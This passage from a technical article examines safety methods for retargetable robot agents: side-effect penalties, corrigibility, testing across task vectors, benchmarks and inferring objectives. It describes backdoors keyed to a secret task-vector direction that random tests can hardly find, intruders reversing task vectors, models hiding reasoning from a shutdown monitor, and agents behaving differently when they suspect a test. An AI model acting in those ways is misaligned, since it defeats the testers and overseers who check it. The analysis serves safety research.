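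The starting point of the comparison also matters. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent opens a door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. If the comparison restarts at every step, the broken vase becomes the expected outcome once the door is open, and the agent has no reason to close it. They therefore compare from the start of the task. A retargetable agent could have the same problem if the comparison restarted with every new task vector.

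A humanoid also needs a sensible definition of doing nothing. Cutting power to the motors would make the robot fall over, so the baseline might have to be standing still.

*Be Considerate* (2021) points out that these measures cover only what the agent itself can do. A robot could injure someone without losing any of its own abilities. The paper proposes considering other agents' abilities too. BFM-Zero's objectives describe only its own body, so a penalty based on them could apply to a fall but not to a broken vase or an injured person. Someone with the weights could also leave the penalty out.

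### Corrigibility as a fixed aim

An agent is *corrigible* if it has no incentive to stop authorised people from correcting it or shutting it down. A developer could try to make corrigibility a permanent aim while letting specifiers change all the agent's other aims.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes a way to build such a limit into almost any goal. In one example, an agent can walk straight to its target, but someone may ask it to shut down on the way. It can ignore the request, or take a detour first to press a button that prevents such requests. Hudson first lets the agent refuse requests without penalty, so the detour gains it nothing. The agent then values each action as if it were going to refuse, but receives a small bonus for accepting. The values below are invented and use a bonus of 1.

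| Action | Original value | New value |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse updates | **10** | 10 |
| Go straight, accept updates | 5 | **11** |
| Press the button first, refuse updates | 8 | 8 |
| Press the button first, accept updates | 8 | 9 |

The agent now goes straight to the target and accepts a shutdown request. The new reward already includes the predicted long-term value of each action, so the agent only has to maximise its immediate reward. Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible and does not reduce performance, as long as the original goal does not include preserving itself. The agent may still block updates if doing so loses it no reward. In experiments, the method worked in small grid worlds, and a version of it in a prompt made language models less likely to hide their reasoning from a monitor that could shut them down.

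Standard FB training already gives the agent no incentive to resist a new task vector, so the transformation would matter more for physical shutdown and for a program that chooses the task vectors.

Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose making corrigibility a foundation model's only permanent goal. The person in charge, called the principal, would supply any other goals as instructions. Their paper sets out a research plan and reports no experiments. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead has the agent pursue a separate base goal whenever this doesn't conflict with corrigibility. It proves that an agent is exactly corrigible in a simple one-round game with an off switch. For longer periods, it gives an upper limit on the probability of a violation, taking into account errors in learning and planning.

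The main objection is that a corrigible agent also obeys a malicious principal. Potham and Harms accept this consequence. In one of their examples, the principal asks for a pamphlet denying the Holocaust, and they classify an agent that refuses as not corrigible. They therefore call for "technical limits preventing certain harmful actions regardless of principal commands", but do not explain how to build them.

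For an FB robot, corrigibility would have to be a property of the program that chooses the task vectors, because the policy's inputs don't show who is in charge. A corrigible program would let an owner correct a mistake, but it would also accept commands from an intruder who gained access to the authorised channel. Someone with the weights wouldn't need that channel, because they could run the policy with a different program.

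## How can an agent be tested before its objective is known?

A developer who wants a limit to hold for every objective has to test it before knowing what the objectives will be. Testing a single-purpose robot means trying one policy in many situations. In a retargetable robot, each task vector selects a different policy, so the developer must also choose which task vectors to try. For example, a robot that walks for 1,000 hours without falling may still fall the first time someone asks it to stand on one leg.

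### Capability, propensity and fidelity

*Capability* is what the agent can do under some objective, *propensity* is what it does under the objectives people are likely to choose, and *fidelity* is how closely it follows a particular specifier's objective. If $h(z)$ is the expected harm under the task vector $z$ and $p(z)$ is how often specifiers choose it, the three tests measure

$$\max_z h(z), \qquad \sum_z p(z)\,h(z), \qquad V_r^*(s) - V_r^{\pi_z}(s).$$

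The last expression is the reward the agent loses compared with the best possible policy for $r$.

Results on the three can differ widely. Suppose $s_2$ is forbidden in the three-state environment. Half the specifiers want the prize at $s_1$ and set the reward $(0,3,-1)$, and the other half want the agent to stay at $s_0$ and set $(1,0,-1)$. An accurate agent has a three-number $B$. A blurred agent has the shortened $B$, which gives $s_1$ and $s_2$ the same features, and breaks ties in favour of $s_2$. A stuck agent stays at $s_0$ whatever the task vector is.

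| Agent | Can any objective send it to $s_2$? | Share of these tasks in which it enters $s_2$ | Reward earned when the prize is at $s_1$ (best: 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Yes | 0% | 6 |
| Blurred | Yes | 50% | −2 |
| Stuck | No | 0% | 0 |

The accurate agent gets the same result as the blurred one on a capability test and the same result as the stuck one on a propensity test, even though the stuck agent is safe only because it can't do anything useful. The accurate agent's 0% also depends on who specifies the objective, since it would go to $s_2$ if even one person rewarded that.

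### Averages depend on the assumed objectives

Benchmarks usually report an average score over several tasks. Ollivier writes this average as

$$\mathbb{E}_{r \sim \beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0 \sim \rho_0}\left[V_r^{\pi_{z_r}}(s_0)\right],$$

where $\beta$ is the distribution of rewards and $\rho_0$ the distribution of starting states. Nobody knows the real $\beta$ during training, so a tester has to assume one.

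The blurred agent can score anywhere from 0% to 100% of the maximum, depending on which rewards are used to test it. If every reward gives $s_1$ and $s_2$ the same score, the agent earns the maximum. If the reward is 1 at a randomly chosen state and 0 elsewhere, it earns two-thirds of the maximum. If the reward is $(0,1,-1)$ or $(0,-1,1)$ with equal probability, it earns 0 on average, while an accurate agent would earn 2 each time.

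Ollivier showed that developers can train directly for several assumed reward distributions. In *white noise*, the reward at each state is random, centred on zero and unrelated to the reward at any other state. In others, rewards change gradually as the agent moves, or appear at a few random states. With white noise, the best policy for a task vector is the one that maximises the fitted reward. The usual practice of ignoring any part of the reward that the features can't express is therefore right on average if rewards are white noise.

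Prohibitions are different because almost every owner would object if a robot fell on a child, including owners who never thought to mention it. Under a distribution centred on zero, such a fall is equally likely to be good or bad. If the developer uses that distribution for both training and testing, the agent can get an excellent score without learning to avoid such falls.

Ollivier suggests mixing different kinds of reward in training, because features that are ideal for one kind can be nearly useless for another. Testers could also mix goals, gradual rewards, rare penalties and deliberately harmful requests, and report the results for each group separately. An overall average can hide a failure, since an agent that scores 90 on every task has the same average as one that scores 100 on nine tasks out of ten and 0 on the tenth.

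Random tests can still bound the rate of serious failures. If a developer draws 3,000 objectives from $\beta$ and sees no serious failure, the rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. This bound may not hold for a specifier who doesn't choose objectives according to $\beta$.

### Finding the cause of a failure

When an agent scores badly, the developer needs to know which part to fix. Di Ventura and colleagues bound the loss by a sum of three errors:

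$$\|Q_r^* - Q_r^{\tilde\pi}\| \le C_1\,\varepsilon_{\text{inference}} + C_2\,\varepsilon_{\text{reward}} + C_3\,\varepsilon_{\text{approx}} .$$

*Reward error* arises when the features can't express the reward. *Approximation error* arises because networks of limited size, trained on limited data, learn imperfect predictions. *Inference error* arises when the agent can't exactly compute a policy from its predictions and a reward. Generalised policy improvement has this error if none of the stored policies suits the new objective, while universal successor features avoid it.

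FB has no separate reward term in this scheme. The corresponding loss counts as inference error because it comes from assuming that $F^\top B$ can match the successor measure. That assumption fails if the task vector has too few dimensions, and Zheng and colleagues proved that the value errors can then be arbitrarily large for some rewards.

The bound limits the total loss but doesn't identify the cause of a particular failure. To find the cause, a developer could compare several agents on the same simulated task, scoring each by the written reward. Suppose an ordinary agent trained on the written reward earns 100, an ordinary agent trained on the fitted reward $B(s)^\top z$ earns 80, and the FB agent earns 50. The features then account for 20 of the 50 points lost. The other 30 come from imperfect training, because, as Ollivier points out, FB's policies are guaranteed to be optimal for the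 fitted reward only if $F$ is perfect. If a search finds another task vector that earns 65, switching to that vector recovers 15 of those 30 points without retraining.

Bad sensor data can cause similar failures. Jeen added random noise to the states of a simulated walker and fed the noisy states to different parts of an FB agent. The agent misidentified the task when $B$ received them, and its own state when $F$ and the policy did. A robot that appears to be ignoring its instructions might therefore need a sensor repaired rather than a better reward.

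### Why nobody can test every task vector

Multiplying a task vector by a positive number doesn't change the best policy, so a tester only has to cover its possible directions. For vectors of length $d$, the directions within 30° of any one vector make up at most

$$\tfrac12\,(\sin 30^\circ)^{d-1} = 2^{-d}$$

of the total. To come within 30° of every direction of a 50-number vector, a tester therefore needs at least $2^{50}$ vectors, or about $10^{15}$. At one test per second, this would take 36 million years. BFM-Zero's 256-number vectors would need more than $10^{77}$ tests.

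Even this coverage would leave gaps. With a normalised $B$, vectors 30° apart represent fitted rewards with a similarity of 0.87, where 1 means identical, and a small change in the reward can make the agent take a different route. But many directions produce nearly the same behaviour, and a tester who knows which harms matter doesn't need to test every direction.

If the FB representation is exact, a directed search for some harms needs only one vector. Suppose a tester writes a reward for swinging the arms as fast as possible and calculates its task vector, $z_h$. The resulting policy is optimal for that reward, so no other task vector can make the arms swing faster by this measure. With a trained network, the usual formula can miss behaviors the policy can produce, so the tester should also search for better vectors. For example, BFM-Zero could balance on one leg with a 4 kg load only with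 a vector found by search.

Harm can also be a side effect of an ordinary objective. An FB agent can predict how much arm-swinging the policy for any $z$ will produce, as $F(s,a,z)^\top z_h$, just as it can predict costs. A program could rank millions of ordinary requests by this number and simulate the worst ones, but the predictions may be wrong, and a dangerous request could then rank too low to be simulated. Jeen found that, in a simulated maze, FB predicted higher values when its dataset was smaller and less varied, although the resulting policies all earned little reward.

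To test for harm to objects or people that $B$ doesn't represent, the tester has to add those objects or people to the simulator and score what happens. The search should also include sequences of task vectors, since one such sequence made BFM-Zero open a door. If the search finds no harm, harm may still be possible, because someone with the weights can search longer and might find it.

A dishonest developer could train a robot to misbehave only when its task vector points close to one secret direction. There are so many possible directions that, if the vector has 50 numbers, a random test would have less than one chance in $10^{15}$ of coming within 30° of the secret one.

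### Good motion does not mean faithful steering

RoboSteer, a benchmark that Gao and colleagues released in October 2026, tests how well behavioral foundation models follow instructions. It has 773,716 tasks at three levels. At level one, a model reproduces a motion or completes a partial one. Level two adds a constraint, such as moving faster or keeping the arms still. Level three strings together instructions from text, audio, video and images.

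Each of the nine models first gets a motion score out of 1,000, which depends on how closely its movements resemble the reference motions and match the input. The steering score at level $l$ is

$$\text{steering}_l = \text{motion} \times \text{IR}_1 \times \dots \times \text{IR}_l ,$$

where each IR ("intention realisation") is a number from 0 to 1 for how well the model met the requirements of that level.

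Dividing the level-two steering score by the motion score for the same tasks gives the share of constraints a model satisfied. These are the results for the six models that accept text, with their motion scores from level one:

| Model | Motion score | Faster or slower | Turn left or right | Keep arms or legs still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | 114 | 51% | 4% | 0.7% |
| LoM | 105 | 55% | 8% | 1.5% |
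| MotionCraft | 115 | 54% | 12% | 9.8% |
| TextOp | 83 | 50% | 25% | 0.3% |
| UniAct | 102 | 50% | 0% | 6.4% |
| UH-1 | 97 | 56% | 19% | 11.2% |

GEM has nearly the best motion score but almost never kept the requested limbs still. The speed results look better than they are because any change in the right direction counts as success. About half of the requests are for a faster motion and half for a slower one, so a model that always produced a long motion regardless of the request would pass about half the time. For turning, the robot passes if it moves at least 10 cm and ends up within 60° of the requested direction. A robot moving that far in a random direction would pass a third of the time, more often than any of these models did.

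Keeping a limb still is the closest thing in RoboSteer to a prohibition, and Gao and colleagues found it the hardest constraint. Some of the failures may have arisen before the instruction reached the model being tested, because a small language model first merged each action and constraint into one short command. RoboSteer doesn't test physical interaction with people or objects.

Under the formula, scores should fall from level to level, but every model that took both tests scored higher at level three than at level two. GEM scored 16 at level two and 42 at level three with text. Part of the reason, according to the appendix, is that the level-one steering score always equals the motion score on level-two tasks, so $\text{IR}_1$ is 1 and no level-one failures carry over. The level-three scores are too high to include level-two failures, so they must leave those out too. Comparing scores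 across levels therefore can't show whether combined instructions are harder to follow than single constraints.

RoboSteer is even less informative about FB agents. BFM-Zero was tested only on a level-one task, in which it received a complete reference motion. For such tasks, the benchmark sets $\text{IR}_1$ to 1, so BFM-Zero's motion and steering scores are equal by definition, and both are 95. Gao and colleagues did not test whether BFM-Zero follows a reward.

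### Recovering what the agent knows about its surroundings

An inspector could also examine what the agent has learned about the consequences of its actions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that is good at a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works, and that an inspector can recover this knowledge from the agent's choices alone.

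The theorem concerns agents that pursue sequences of sub-goals, including either-or choices between sequences. Suppose the agent's chance of success is always at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible, for goals with up to $n$ steps. An inspector can then estimate the probability $P$ that an action leads to a particular next state, with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}} .$$

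Suppose a robot slips on a wet tile 30% of the time. The inspector gives it a choice of two goals. It can raise its left arm and then slip at most $k$ times in ten steps on the tile, or raise its right arm and then slip more than $k$ times in ten steps. A capable robot picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. When $k=2$, the chance of more than two slips is 62%, so it raises its right arm. When $k=3$, the chance of at most three slips is 65%, so it raises its left. The switch at 3 out of 10 gives an estimate of 30%. The inspector only needs to see which arm the robot raises first for each $k$, and doesn't need access to its weights.

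Relative to their probability, rare events are harder to estimate than common ones. With $n=101$ and $\delta=0.5$, the error for an event with a probability of 0.5 is at most 0.1. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the bound is 0.006, which is six times the probability. An agent can therefore satisfy the theorem's conditions without learning about a rare accident.

Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed some goals completely, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can only partly observe, and it requires the agent to be good at far fewer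 goals.

The original theorem assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes irreversible events such as breaking a vase. The method also doesn't transfer directly to FB, because a single task vector can't express "slip at most three times in ten attempts". But an inspector who has $F$ and $B$ can use a more direct method. The successor measure satisfies

$$M^\pi(s,a,\cdot) = \sum_{s_1} P(s_1 \mid s,a)\left[\mathbf{1}_{s_1} + \gamma\, M^\pi(s_1,\pi(s_1),\cdot)\right],$$

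where $\mathbf{1}_{s_1}$ is 1 at $s_1$ and 0 elsewhere. If the inspector knows $M$, this is a set of linear equations for $P$.

In the three-state environment, with a policy that takes $a_1$ at $s_0$, the bracketed terms for $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are $(1,1,0)$, $(0,2,0)$ and $(0,0,2)$. The successor measure for $a_0$ is $(1,1,0)$, so the only solution is that $a_0$ leads to $s_0$ with certainty. The method works here even though $s_1$ and $s_2$ are absorbing. With a short task vector, the recovered model would be as blurred as the predictions.

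An inspector could use such a model to check for specific dangers. For example, the model might show whether the robot has learned that its rewards end once someone reaches the off switch. Finding this prediction would not prove that the robot acts on it. Richens and colleagues likewise stress that their theorem shows what information a policy contains, not how the agent uses it.

### Can an observer infer the objective?

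An observer monitoring a robot in use has the reverse problem of working out its objective from its behaviour. For an FB agent, the observer could reuse the methods for imitating a demonstration, such as averaging $B$ over the states the robot visits.

An agent's behaviour rarely identifies a unique objective. An accurate agent in the three-state environment goes straight to $s_1$ whether the reward is $(0,1,0)$, $(0,3,-1)$ or $(0,3,-1000)$. An observer can tell that $s_1$ is the target but not how strongly the specifier wants the agent to avoid $s_2$. Richens and colleagues note that, in general, an observer can determine a reward fully only by seeing optimal behaviour in several environments. Two objectives can also produce the same actions until it is too late to intervene. For example, a robot fetching a knife to cut bread at first acts much like one fetching it to hurt someone.

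Checking whether the robot is following a known task vector is easier. Suppose the owner's log contains the vector for $(0,1,-1)$, but an intruder has reversed the signs of the vector on the robot. If each action is three times as likely under the reversed vector as under the logged one, ten actions multiply the observer's initial odds in favor of the reversed vector by 59,049. BFM-Zero takes ten actions in a fifth of a second. This test needs an accurate estimate of how likely each action is, and it works less well if a program changes the task vector every few steps.

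### Agents that may suspect a test

Another problem is that some language-model agents write that they may be in a test, and an agent that treats a situation as a test may behave differently. Its good behaviour is then weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

An FB policy can behave differently in a test than in deployment, even though it receives no description of its situation and standard training gives it no incentive to appear safe. For example, BFM-Zero's policy receives a short history of its observations and actions, so it may respond differently to a simulator's friction than to a real floor's. A more realistic simulator can reduce that difference. If a language model chooses the robot's task vectors, the tester also has to consider that the language model, unlike the policy, may infer that it is being tested and choose differently.

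### What a developer can certify

A developer can certify some facts about the trained networks once, including what information $B$ receives, how well its features fit a published set of rewards, and how much harm a directed search produced for each named danger. A useful certificate would also list the robot, simulator, objectives and amount of searching. Retraining the networks or moving them to another body would invalidate the test results.

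If the customer can use only an approved list of task vectors, the developer can test every policy the customer will use. The developer can also test switches between them. A list of 100 vectors allows 9,900 switches, and testing each once for ten seconds takes 27.5 hours. This wouldn't cover longer sequences or every position in which a switch could happen, but it might catch a robot that falls when it goes from kicking to crouching.

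If customers can set any reward, the developer can't run these tests in advance. It can supply a program that compares the fitted reward with the written one, simulates the result and blocks the task vector if either check fails, but the customer has to say which states are dangerous and provide a model of the building. The tests have to be repeated when the reward, the load or the surroundings change. For example, the developer's results for flat floors no longer apply if a customer moves a robot from a flat warehouse to a house with stairs. If a program chooses the task vectors, it has to be tested together with the robot.
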